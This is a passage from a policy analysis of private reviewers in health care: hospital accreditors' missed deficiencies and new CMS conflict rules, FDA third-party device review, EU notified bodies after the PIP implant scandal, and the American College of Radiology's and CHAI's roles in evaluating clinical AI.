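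disparity rate = share of facilities with a serious deficiency × share of those that the accreditor missed

Between 2017 and 2019, state inspectors carried out 363 validation surveys of hospitals, including psychiatric ones. They found serious deficiencies in 185 (51 per cent), and the accreditors had missed them in 158 of those (85 per cent). The disparity rate, which is the number of missed cases as a share of all surveys, was 44 per cent. In 369 surveys of home health agencies and hospices, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 57, and the accreditors had missed them in 50. The disparity rate was only 14 per cent, although the accreditors missed 88 per cent of the deficient facilities, slightly more than in hospitals. The rate was lower because fewer of the facilities had serious problems. For the same reason, a hospital accreditor's rate would fall if hospitals improved, even if its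 inspectors were no more observant.

The 85 per cent miss rate is also no better than the 78 per cent GAO found in the early 2000s, although Congress strengthened CMS's authority in between. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of accreditors.

### How many of the misses were real?

Accreditors and hospitals have objected to the validation surveys for years, mainly because the two inspections happen at different times and the hospital may have changed in between. They add that hospitals often correct problems straight after the accreditor leaves. But corrections would lower the disparity rate, because state inspectors would find fewer problems. Only hospitals that got worse within 60 days could raise it. Some probably did relax after passing, but this is unlikely to explain most of the misses, particularly as CMS was supposed to exclude problems that arose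 after the accreditor's visit.

A better objection is that inspectors disagree. They have to judge whether a deficiency is serious enough to be condition-level, and an accreditor may have noticed the same problem and rated it as minor. Two state teams inspecting the same hospital would also disagree some of the time, and the disparity rate doesn't adjust for that. It also leaves out anything the accreditor found and the state did not. The true miss rate is therefore probably below 85 per cent, but we can't tell from these figures how far below.

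There is separate evidence that some of the misses were real. From June 2018 to August 2019, CMS also had state inspectors accompany the accreditors' inspectors on 30 visits and watch them work. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when a finding needed more investigation, and some relied on yes-or-no checklists, which can miss subtle problems that run through a whole hospital. In some cases, inspectors may have accepted a hospital's word that it complied, without checking documents or looking for themselves. Tight budgets or habit could explain these lapses without any wish to please the hospital, and an accreditor competing on price has a reason to keep inspections short.

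### Patients' outcomes

Missed deficiencies matter less if they do not harm patients. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (BMJ, 2018), Lam and colleagues tested whether accredited hospitals have better patient outcomes. They compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state agencies had inspected instead. The data covered about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 or over, admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common kinds of surgery.

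Among the medical patients, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at state-inspected ones. This difference was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The death rate after surgery was 2.4 per cent at both. Accredited hospitals had a slightly lower readmission rate for medical patients (22.4 per cent against 23.2 per cent), while patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors.

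The medical figures lean in favor of accreditation, but hospitals choose which kind of inspection to have, and those that choose state inspection tend to be smaller and more rural. Statistical adjustment can account for only some of that difference, and the rest could hide a benefit of accreditation or create a false one. The study also compares accreditation with government inspection, so it cannot show whether either is better than no inspection.

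The study's results are compatible with accreditors missing a large share of deficiencies. Plunkett reports in *2020 Report to Congress* that the deficiencies accreditors missed were mostly in the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. A blocked fire exit is dangerous, but it will almost never affect a hospital's monthly death rate. Poor infection control might, so the study offers some reassurance about that. It is weak evidence about rare disasters, which are a large part of the reason for inspecting hospitals.

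### The new rule on consulting

CMS started to look into accreditors' consulting after a Wall Street Journal article in September 2017. It asked for comments in *Accrediting Organizations Conflict of Interest and Consulting Services* (2018) and received 128. About half the commenters, mostly accreditors and the facilities that used their consultants, saw no conflict of interest. CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024, in *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflict of Interest* (2024). It adopted most of them in June 2026, and they take effect on 16 June 2027.

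Under the new rule, an accreditor may not sell consulting to a facility before its first inspection, in the 12 months before each later inspection, or in response to a complaint the accreditor has received about it. Consulting remains legal in the first 24 months of the usual 36-month cycle. The consulting arm must have separate staff, and inspectors may not advertise its services to the facilities they accredit. An accreditor that breaks the limits on consulting can face a formal review or lose its approval. An accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees may not take part in judging a facility if they or their close relatives have had ties to it in the past two years. That ban does not name board members, although CMS had asked for comments on whether their ties to hospitals were a conflict.

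CMS also gave way on how often accreditors must report. It had wanted reports on their consulting every six months and inspectors' declarations of interest every year. Accreditors will now have to supply both only on request and when they apply for approval or renewal, which happens at least every six years.

Accreditors replied that they already had firewalls, which are rules separating consulting staff from inspectors. If inspectors do not know which hospitals have bought consulting, they cannot favour them. One accreditor added that GAO had reviewed its firewall and found no cause for concern. CMS answered that the conflict could affect the decision to accredit even if it did not affect the inspection. It also had some evidence of breaches. One hospital employee said that an accreditor's staff had aggressively marketed its consulting to them, and a state inspector had watched an accreditor's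 team give hospital staff detailed coaching just before an inspection. These two incidents show that a written policy does not guarantee separation, though they do not show that firewalls usually fail.

The restrictions should reduce last-minute coaching, but they do much less to reduce the financial incentive. An accreditor that inspects a hospital in June 2028 may sell it consulting until June 2030, so it still has future sales to protect when it decides what to report. It could also be tempted to exaggerate problems so that it can sell help with fixing them. The hospital still pays the ordinary accreditation fee, which it can take to another accreditor.

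It is unclear how much harm the consulting has done. CMS argues mainly from incentives, and it told one commenter that it had seen no evidence that large facilities with consultants consistently did better in inspections than small ones without them. A limit is still reasonable, because hospitals can buy similar advice from someone who does not inspect them.

### Watching the inspectors instead

The same rule abolishes the 60-day validation surveys, which CMS had suspended during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2024 CMS had proposed keeping them and adding direct observation, in which government observers accompany the accreditor's team. Most commenters wanted the surveys phased out or dropped because they burdened hospitals and, in the commenters' view, were inaccurate. CMS agreed and adopted only direct observation.

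This also changes what the agency measures. The new "process disparity rate" is the share of Medicare's conditions that the accreditor should have examined but did not. If observers expect an inspection to cover 100 conditions and it covers 75, the rate is 25 per cent. In the first pilot, the average for hospitals was 10 per cent over 11 visits. This is not comparable with the 42 per cent figure, because the new rate measures only whether the accreditor examined each condition. An accreditor that examined every condition but overlooked every problem would have a rate of zero.

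Direct observation lets both teams see the hospital on the same day, which answers the objection about timing. Observers can also see why an inspector misses something and dispute a finding on the spot. The drawback is that the inspectors know someone is watching. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best people, and it reports that this did not happen in the pilot, but ordinary inspectors may also be more careful when observed. Observed visits are meant to be unannounced to the accreditor as well as the hospital, yet CMS told accreditors about them in advance during the pilot and says it may have to be flexible about this in future. State inspectors will still investigate complaints at accredited hospitals, which will provide some independent evidence of missed problems, though not from a representative sample of hospitals.

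The rule makes the consequences of a poor result more serious for an accreditor. Until now, CMS has responded to high disparity rates with conversations and letters. Under the rule, an accreditor that falls below an acceptable standard will have ten business days to submit a plan of correction, which CMS will publish once it has approved it. This raises L in the formula a little, but p may well fall.

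### Why mammography may have done better

Nobody measures the two schemes on the same scale, so their results can only be compared loosely. The most convincing explanation for the difference is the amount of independent checking. Government inspectors visit mammography clinics every year whatever the accreditor has said, but in 2019 they re-inspected about 3 per cent of accredited hospitals, because deemed status is supposed to make government inspection unnecessary. Annual visits catch bad clinics even if the accreditor is careless, so some of the improvement in mammography may be due to the inspectors, and the College's share is uncertain.

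Mammography is also easier to check than hospital care. A second physician can look at the same mammogram, and a phantom contains a known number of specks. A hospital inspector has a few days to judge thousands of activities, most of which nobody can observe again. So some of the gap would probably remain even if the College accredited hospitals and the Joint Commission accredited mammography clinics.

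Competition is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. Most clinics have little choice of accreditor, while a hospital has several, which should make hospital accreditors more eager to please the hospitals. But the Joint Commission had much less competition in 2002, when it accredited 82 per cent of hospitals, and GAO's figures show that it missed most deficient hospitals then too. Board members' ties to hospitals are no better an explanation, since radiologists also govern the College.

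The suspicion that selling consulting makes accreditors lenient is the easiest of these to test, because only four of the nine accreditors sell it. If it is correct, those four should miss more serious deficiencies than the other five do in similar hospitals. The 60-day surveys were the best source of data for that comparison, but CMS has now ended them.

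## Private reviewers of medical devices in the United States and Europe

The United States and the European Union both let private organisations review medical devices before they go on sale, but give the reviewers very different powers. An American reviewer only advises the FDA, which makes the final decision on every device. In Europe, a manufacturer can sell a device with a private body's certificate, without a regulator's approval of the product. The American scheme has stayed small, partly because the FDA kept repeating the reviewers' work. The European scheme covers far more devices, including the riskiest. Its best-known failure left hundreds of thousands of women with breast implants that could contain industrial silicone.

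### The 510(k) route

American law sorts devices into three classes by risk, with bandages in class I, MRI scanners and infusion pumps in class II, and pacemakers in class III. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to submit clinical trial data. According to *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023), about 99 per cent of the devices the FDA reviews take an easier route called 510(k), after a section of the law.

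Under 510(k), the manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device already on the market, and tries to show that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. Their technology must also be the same, or differ only in ways that raise no questions about safety or effectiveness. If it differs, the FDA usually asks for performance data. The agency clears about 3,000 devices a year this way. A 2026 petition seeks to exempt some imaging AI from the process.

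A reviewer can correctly find a device equivalent to its predicate and still pass an unsafe device, because the predicate may be unsafe too. Small changes can also add up over many rounds of review, until the newest device has little in common with the first. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 per cent had been recalled. The chance of a recall was about nine percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls.

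### Advising the FDA

Congress put third-party review into law in 1997, after a pilot. A manufacturer with an eligible device can send its application to a private reviewer that the FDA has recognised. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria, asks the manufacturer to fix any gaps, and sends the file to the agency with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for answers to its questions.

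Reviewers must be independent of manufacturers and may not design, make, promote or sell devices, according to FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program*. They also may not sell regulatory consulting, a stricter rule than CMS's new one for hospital accreditors. But the manufacturer chooses the reviewer, negotiates the fee with it, and pays no separate fee to the FDA, according to Freyr Solutions' *FDA 510(k) Third Party Review*.

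Only class I and II devices are eligible for third-party review, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025). Miller and colleagues write that the law excludes devices with no predicate, permanent implants, and equipment that sustains or supports life. In 2020 the FDA also removed complex devices that private reviewers found difficult to evaluate from the list of eligible devices.

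The reviewers almost never recommend against clearing a device. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers October 2022 to March 2026. By the end of that period, 233 submissions had reached a final outcome, and the reviewers had recommended clearance for all of them. The FDA cleared 203 and refused nine. The other 21 ended without a ruling, mostly because the manufacturer withdrew.

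These figures could mean that private reviewers are afraid to upset their clients, but there are other explanations. Reviewers send problems back to the manufacturer before they write a recommendation, and a manufacturer with a hopeless device may give up then, so the device never enters the figures. The FDA also cleared 90 per cent of the class I and II devices submitted through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, according to a GAO report cited in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. That is close to the 87 per cent it cleared after private review. Private reviewers handle simpler devices, though, so their rate should perhaps have been higher.

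The FDA's final say also gives manufacturers a reason to pay for a careful review. A favourable opinion is of little use if the agency then rejects the device or delays it with queries. A careless reviewer is therefore likely to lose clients, whereas a careless hospital accreditor may keep them. This incentive lasts only as long as the FDA reads the files properly. If it accepted every recommendation, manufacturers would have good reason to look for the most lenient reviewer.

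### Doing the work twice

By 2018 the programme was saving the FDA little work. The agency acknowledged in a plan that year that its staff routinely repeated private reviews for many types of device. Some of those devices were too complex for the programme, and the private reviewers lacked the FDA's internal training and its confidential records of earlier devices. The FDA aimed for at least 85 per cent of submissions to need no substantive second review by late 2021.

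The plan borrowed a method from factory inspection. The FDA would repeat each of a new reviewer's assessments until a set number had proved sound. It would then accept the next few unchecked and audit one, and the gap between audits would grow as long as the reviewer did well. If an audit found a submission that broke the programme's rules, the FDA could go back to repeating all of that reviewer's work. This saves effort by concentrating checks on reviewers who have not yet earned trust, but a reviewer with a long clean record faces few checks and could start to work less thoroughly.

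The table shows how often the FDA sent queries and how long the process took, from the reviewer receiving the file to the FDA's decision. The first three rows come from a 2021 assessment of the programme by the consultancy Booz Allen for the FDA.

| Fiscal year | FDA queries per 100 files | Average days to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57 | 170 |
| 2019 | 44 | 158 |
| 2020 | 35 | 185 |
| 2023 | 25 | 158 |
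| 2024 | 28 | 149 |
| 2025 | 31 | 141 |

Queries became much less common after 2018, but the decline then stopped, and later figures suggest that the programme is still short of its 85 per cent target. A query does not always mean that the reviewer missed a danger. Booz Allen found that manufacturers and reviewers could resolve many queries by explanation, without new data. It also found that the most common topics, labelling and performance testing, caused trouble in applications sent directly to the FDA as well.

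The scheme was originally faster than review by the FDA alone. In fiscal 2002 its devices took an average of 77 days, 20 per cent less than comparable ones outside the scheme, according to Healthcare Packaging's *More questions reported about medical device reviews*. By 2018–20 the average was between 158 and 185 days, while the FDA's target for ordinary 510(k)s was 116 to 124. The scheme's average includes the days manufacturers spent correcting their applications, and most of the time passed before the file reached the agency. The average for the first half of fiscal 2026 was 106 days, but this will probably rise as slower files are decided, since 15 of the 43 were still waiting for a decision.

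Manufacturers have largely lost interest in the programme, whose share of 510(k) submissions fell from 9.3 per cent in 2008 to 2.4 per cent in 2020. Nine organisations are on the FDA's list, but two of them, Regulatory Technology Services and Third Party Review Group, handled 226 of the 233 recent submissions. In 2021 the FDA expelled a tenth, Accelerated Device Approval Services, for misrepresenting the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer. The organisation had also misled a client about its dealings with the FDA.

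Nobody seems to have published a comparison of recalls after private review and after review by FDA staff alone. A simple comparison would show little about which kind of review works better, because the private reviewers get the easier devices. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices, despite much tougher review. The most likely reason is that they were more dangerous to begin with.

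Miller and colleagues want to expand the programme by sending a minimum share of some kinds of device to private reviewers, which would give those organisations steady work and help them keep good staff. This is sensible, particularly as the FDA struggles to hire specialists. Some of their other proposals would weaken the programme's safeguards. They would let reviewers sell consulting behind a firewall, make some private reviews binding, and publish clearance rates so that reviewers could compete on them. Manufacturers could use the published rates to see which reviewer was most likely to favour clearance, and the FDA could no longer correct the reviews that were binding.

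### Notified bodies

In the European Union, a manufacturer of anything but the lowest-risk devices generally needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body. The certificate allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. National regulators supervise the notified bodies and can act against dangerous products, but they do not usually review each device before sale. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012), an article in the British medical journal BMJ, explains that this applies even to hip replacements and pacemakers.

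In the condition for honest reporting, a European body therefore has a similar V and q to an American reviewer, but a much lower p. The FDA sees every American file within weeks, whereas a European body's mistake may come to light only after the device has failed in patients.

### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. It had approval to use medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial kind. Breast implants were in Europe's highest risk class, so PIP needed a notified body and hired TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company.

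TÜV had to examine the implant's design file and audit PIP's quality system, the procedures and records the company used to control production. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times, always with notice. They did not test finished implants or inspect PIP's business records. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the related paperwork before the auditors came.

The French medicines regulator, not TÜV, uncovered the fraud. Surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and in March 2010 its inspectors went to the factory and found the industrial silicone. The regulator then took the implants off the market. In 2013 a criminal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud. The company was insolvent by then, so many of the women sued TÜV.

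One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received implants in 2008 and had them removed after the scandal broke. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) describes TÜV as the body PIP had appointed to audit its quality system. Schmitt argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

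TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. This is a serious defence, because a quality-system audit depends on the company's records, and PIP was falsifying them. But the deception worked only because the auditors relied on those records and announced their visits. If TÜV had tested a few implants from hospital shelves, as the AMA's chemists did with headache powders from shops, it would probably have exposed PIP years earlier.

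The case is better evidence of weak detection than of capture, because the facts can be explained without assuming that TÜV knew of the fraud and kept quiet. TÜV may have had less reason to look closely because its client could replace it, but the facts above do not prove that.

### Who owed what to patients

Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of TÜV. The Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records, according to a summary by the European Court of Justice (2017). It had to take all necessary steps only once it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, and PIP had worked hard to avoid arousing suspicion.

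The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices. But it left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from notified bodies (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017.

French courts disagreed over whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. The loss from a false pass, L, can therefore be large, but establishing this in France took over a decade of litigation. A penalty this slow and uncertain is unlikely to have much influence on how an auditor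 plans its next visit.

### A fictitious hip

In 2012 the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested notified bodies with a fictitious hip replacement, the "Changi", based on a metal-on-metal implant that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide. Their dossier reported tests in which the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body. Undercover reporters took it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for price quotes, according to Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices*.

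Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* records that bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval. A representative of one body told the reporters that it was on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. That body also varied its fee according to whether the product passed. Two bodies in Turkey, which can also issue CE certificates, offered to loosen their requirements to speed up approval. Bodies also sought customers well beyond Europe. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a meeting in Seoul where the reporters posed as staff of a Chinese device company.

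Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports the organisations' replies. The Czech body, ITC, said it had complied with the law, and EVPU, another accused body, declined to comment to the Telegraph. SGS, a large inspection company, said its technical review would have caught the problem and denied the hip a CE mark. This may well be true. The reporters dealt mostly with people who wanted their business, and no body issued a final certificate, so the investigation is better evidence of how notified bodies attracted clients than of how they reviewed devices. But a manufacturer needs only one certificate, so even if 12 of the 14 bodies would have refused the hip after a full review, either of the other two could have cleared it for sale across the EU.

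### Regulation 2017/745

The EU adopted Regulation 2017/745 in 2017, and it applied from May 2021. It kept private certification but was intended to correct the weaknesses that PIP and the fake hip had exposed.

Designation as a notified body in the EU has become harder because a national authority can no longer approve an applicant in its country alone. A joint team, with experts from the European Commission and other member states, also assesses the applicant and inspects its premises. The EU began joint assessments in 2013, and they make it harder for a country to attract certification business by supervising its notified bodies lightly. After designation, notified bodies face regular reassessment.

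Notified bodies must audit manufacturers every year and make at least one unannounced visit every five years, when they must test samples of the product or from the production line. The Court had said that the old law contained no general duty of this kind. As a rule, a lead auditor must not work on the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which fits Tirole's advice to keep such relationships short. The pay of managers and assessors must not depend on the results of their assessments.

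The regulation also limits manufacturers' ability to shop around for a lenient notified body. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at the same time for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. These rules would have made it harder to take the Changi hip from one body to the next until one accepted it. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays its first notified body, so a body with a reputation for leniency can still attract clients.

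The evidence that the new rules caused delays is much stronger than the evidence that they made patients safer. Every existing notified body had to qualify again, and older devices needed new certificates under stricter standards of evidence. The remaining bodies could not keep up. Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* (2026) reports backlogs, slower innovation and a risk of device shortages, and says some companies have reconsidered launching products in Europe. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. The postponements also make the regulation's benefits hard to measure, because many devices stayed on sale under their old certificates.

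The shortage may help notified bodies stay independent. A body with a long queue loses little if a client leaves, so V and q matter less to it than they did to the bodies competing for business in 2012. The manufacturer also has fewer other bodies to turn to. But an overloaded body is tempted to hurry, and a shortage is a poor way to secure independence if patients are waiting for useful devices.

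### The revision under way

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the rules. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead review them periodically according to risk. Auditors would carry out routine audits every two years and could regularly do them remotely, which the EU had allowed only as an emergency measure during the pandemic. Some software, reusable surgical instruments and active implants would move to lower risk classes, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Manufacturers could also rely on published studies that had not been peer-reviewed, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*.

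The European Parliament's lead negotiator, Oliver Schenk, published a draft report with over 130 amendments on 1 July 2026. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports simpler procedures and would halve assessment fees for small companies that make devices for children or rare conditions. It also wants to exempt some product updates from full reassessment and remove requirements for medical AI that duplicate the EU's AI Act. Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a final law.

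For simple devices with long safety records, at least, it is probably reasonable to audit less often to shorten queues. PIP passed eight audits, so a ninth of the same kind would have been unlikely to catch it. Remote audits are more worrying, because a company that can hide barrels of silicone from visitors can hide them far more easily from a camera held by its own staff. Remote work is safer for checking documents, as long as auditors still visit unannounced to test the product itself.

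## Medical societies and outside laboratories as reviewers of clinical AI

Software that looks for cancer or bleeding on a scan usually counts as a medical device in the United States, and most of it goes on sale through the FDA's 510(k) route. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Two private groups have offered to help judge such tools: the American College of Radiology, which also accredits mammography clinics, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of hospitals, technology companies and others. They are probably the closest precedent for outside testing of frontier AI, because both offered the government expertise that it lacked. But both had a stake in the results, and neither regularly tests products before sale.

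### The College's offer to test algorithms

The College founded its Data Science Institute in 2017. The institute began by writing "use cases", each describing a clinical question that an algorithm could answer and the data needed to judge its answers. The College planned to measure how well algorithms performed at several hospitals and certify them before the FDA reviewed them. In *FDA Software Pre Cert Program*, the College said it was working with the FDA on a proposal to make its validation process a Medical Device Development Tool.

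A development tool is a way of measuring something about a device, such as a questionnaire, a laboratory model or a set of test data. FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)* explains that the tool's creator first proposes a plan for collecting evidence and later submits the evidence. If the FDA qualifies the tool, any manufacturer can use it for the stated purpose, and the agency will not reassess whether it is suitable. The FDA would have examined the College's test once, then used each product's results when deciding whether to clear it. This could have avoided much of the duplication that troubled private review of 510(k) applications. It would also have made any flaw in the test more serious, because the flaw would have affected every product tested.

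The American College of Radiology tried out part of the idea in a project on lung-cancer screening. An FDA-funded programme chose the project as one of its first demonstrations, according to Imaging Technology News' *NEST Program Names ACR Data Science Institute AI Use Case* (2018). NESTcc's *Lung-RADS Assist* lists two Boston hospitals, Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, as sites and four companies as suppliers of algorithms. The plan was to test an algorithm on local data before it reached the market, then record its results with patients in a national registry. Bibb Allen, chief medical officer of the College's Data Science Institute, hoped this would also make the FDA's review more efficient, according to Radiology Business' *5 ways the FDA promises to regulate AI-related medical devices*.

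In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2025) has since listed the measures it considers essential for judging AI in use: sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom the algorithm flags), the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, and error rates for different groups of patients. It would weigh these measures differently for different tasks. For example, it would tolerate fewer missed cases when the finding is urgent, such as bleeding in the skull.

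The FDA qualified 21 development tools between October 2017 and February 2026, none from the College. The reason is unclear. In 2024 the FDA qualified a database of dangerous heart rhythms from the University of California, San Francisco, so it does accept test data from medical institutions. One likely obstacle is that the FDA qualifies a tool only for a stated use. A test for lung nodules would not have covered bleeding in the brain, so the College would have had to collect new evidence for each kind of algorithm.

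### Assess-AI and the advice to hospitals

The College now concentrates on products that hospitals already use. Its Assess-AI registry collects an algorithm's outputs and version number, some facts about the scan and the patient, and the radiologist's final report. Hospitals remove identifying details before sending this data, and they do not send the images. A large language model extracts the radiologist's conclusion from the report, and the registry calculates how often the algorithm agreed with it. Hospitals can then compare their figures with national ones and investigate disagreements themselves. In spring 2026 Assess-AI covered about a dozen tasks, according to The ICE Community. The College's data platform had 2,321 participating facilities in December 2025, but it also serves other programmes, so probably fewer use Assess-AI.

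Agreement with the radiologist is a convenient measure but can mislead. Suppose 100 patients have bleeding in the skull and the algorithm misses ten of them. The radiologist misses five of the same ten, perhaps because the algorithm raised no alarm. The registry then counts 95 cases of bleeding, of which the algorithm found 90, so its sensitivity appears to be about 95 per cent when it is 90. The measure can also make the algorithm look worse than it is, because the registry counts a false alarm when the algorithm detects bleeding that the radiologist overlooked.

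The American College of Radiology accepts that automated checks can be wrong and wants experts to review cases where the algorithm and the radiologist disagree. This review should correct the false alarms, but it can't reveal cases that both missed. The College also plans to collect more of the patient's medical record, which could reveal some of those.

The College also has a recognition scheme for facilities, ARCH-AI. It told the federal health department that a hospital in the scheme attests to following good practice and promises to join Assess-AI if feasible (American College of Radiology, 2026). This is a much weaker check than mammography accreditation because it relies on the hospital's own account.

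In spring 2026 the College's council approved a practice parameter, a set of professional guidelines written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It advises facilities to list the AI they use, test each product locally before relying on it, monitor its performance and decide in advance when to stop using it. The guidelines therefore leave product testing to the customer. The College has described hospitals that spend three to six months on testing, starting with cases whose answers they already know and then running a limited trial on patients. Many small clinics could not afford such testing. The College intends to base a future accreditation programme on the guidelines.

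In the Healthcare AI Challenge, its project with other institutions, radiologists assess draft reports written by generative AI. Of its current work, this comes closest to independent product testing.

### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, petitioned the FDA to exempt several kinds of imaging software from 510(k) review, including software that detects or helps diagnose suspicious findings and software that alerts doctors to urgent scans. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one earlier clearance for a product of this general type could have released others without submitting them to the FDA, although a new triage product would have required an earlier clearance for triage. The manufacturer would have had to monitor its products after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their staff and whose main users could read the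 scans unaided.

The American College of Radiology told its members that manufacturers would save time and money and have more choice over how to test their products. For instance, manufacturers might avoid the studies the FDA usually recommends, in which several doctors read many scans to show that the software improves the doctors' performance.

Harrison.ai argued that regulation was keeping useful software from patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists in the United States by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1 per cent of diagnostic radiology tasks there. But the FDA's 255 clearances in 2025 suggest that many products reach the market. The College puts more of the blame on Medicare, which rarely pays extra for AI, and on software that does not work well with hospitals' other systems. These seem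 better explanations of why hospitals don't use products the FDA has already cleared.

The American College of Radiology (2026) made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition, which the College neither endorsed nor asked the agency to reject. Several aimed to stop companies from using one easy clearance to get exemptions for harder products. Under these, a company with a cleared product for chest X-rays could not claim an exemption for one that reads CT scans. Others called for random audits, a public summary of each product's performance, and regular reviews of whether the exemption was working.

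Under the College's most demanding recommendation, a manufacturer would have to make its product compatible with a national third-party registry, and could sell it only to sites that had signed a contract to take part in the registry for as long as they used the product. The College gave Assess-AI as an example of such a registry.

The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of which opposed the exemption. The agency replied that one clearance does not prove that a company can develop the next product properly. Its evidence came from a review of every application it had cleared over several years under one of the product codes for this kind of software. It had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had an earlier product on the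 market.

The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice a faulty product. Carey explains that when software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether the software is right. This is also a problem for Assess-AI.

Harrison.ai has since made progress through the ordinary regulatory route. In November 2026 it announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to its software for drafting radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency and priority review, but it is not an approval.

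### Bias towards the profession

The College could be biased towards vendors or towards radiologists, who are its members. It works with vendors, and its registry depends partly on their cooperation. If they captured it, it would be too lenient with their products. A bias towards radiologists might instead make it generous to software that helps them and too strict with software that reads scans alone. Radiologists have a reason to restrain autonomous software because it could take away their work, which makes it a substitute in Stigler's terms.

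In 2020 the College and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI until supervised algorithms were in wider use, so that the agency could learn from them. Oakes (2020), in *Radiologists to FDA*, quotes their view that safe autonomous reading of scans was "a long way off".

The College would also have benefited from its own recommendations on the petition. A compulsory registry would have brought it more participants and data, and probably more income. The rule on qualified users would have kept a trained doctor involved in every reading. The College suggested that, with such users in place, manufacturers might no longer need to show that their software improved a doctor's performance, as long as it was accurate on its own, which would have helped companies selling assistive software. In the same month, the College argued that Medicare should recognise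 the extra time radiologists spend checking AI.

The College's safety case is still strong. In the 2020 letter, it asked for tests at several sites, with varied patients and equipment, because an algorithm that works in one hospital can fail in another. It also asked for monitoring after sale, which can catch an algorithm whose accuracy falls when a hospital changes its scanners. The FDA has no stake in radiologists' jobs, yet it rejected the petition for some of the reasons the College's members had raised. The College was also more open to the exemption than most commenters. It suggested the FDA's website as one place for the public summaries and named its own product, Assess-AI, only as an example of a suitable registry.

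The fairest way to separate safety concerns from self-interest is to judge radiologists and software by the same standard, using biopsies or later scans to establish which was right. Assess-AI can't yet do this. The 2020 judgment on autonomous AI also needs new evidence, because AI has improved greatly since then.

A profession that fears being replaced by AI has a reason to fail a sound product, and the condition for honest reporting does not account for this. If a regulator relied on reviewers from that profession, it would therefore have to recheck their rejections as well as their approvals.

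### The Coalition for Health AI

CHAI's plans went well beyond radiology. Brian Anderson, a doctor then at MITRE, a non-profit that advises the government, helped found the coalition in 2021. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national network of laboratories that would test health-care AI models before hospitals used them, help introduce them and monitor them afterwards. Its nine authors included Anderson, other CHAI leaders and two federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology.

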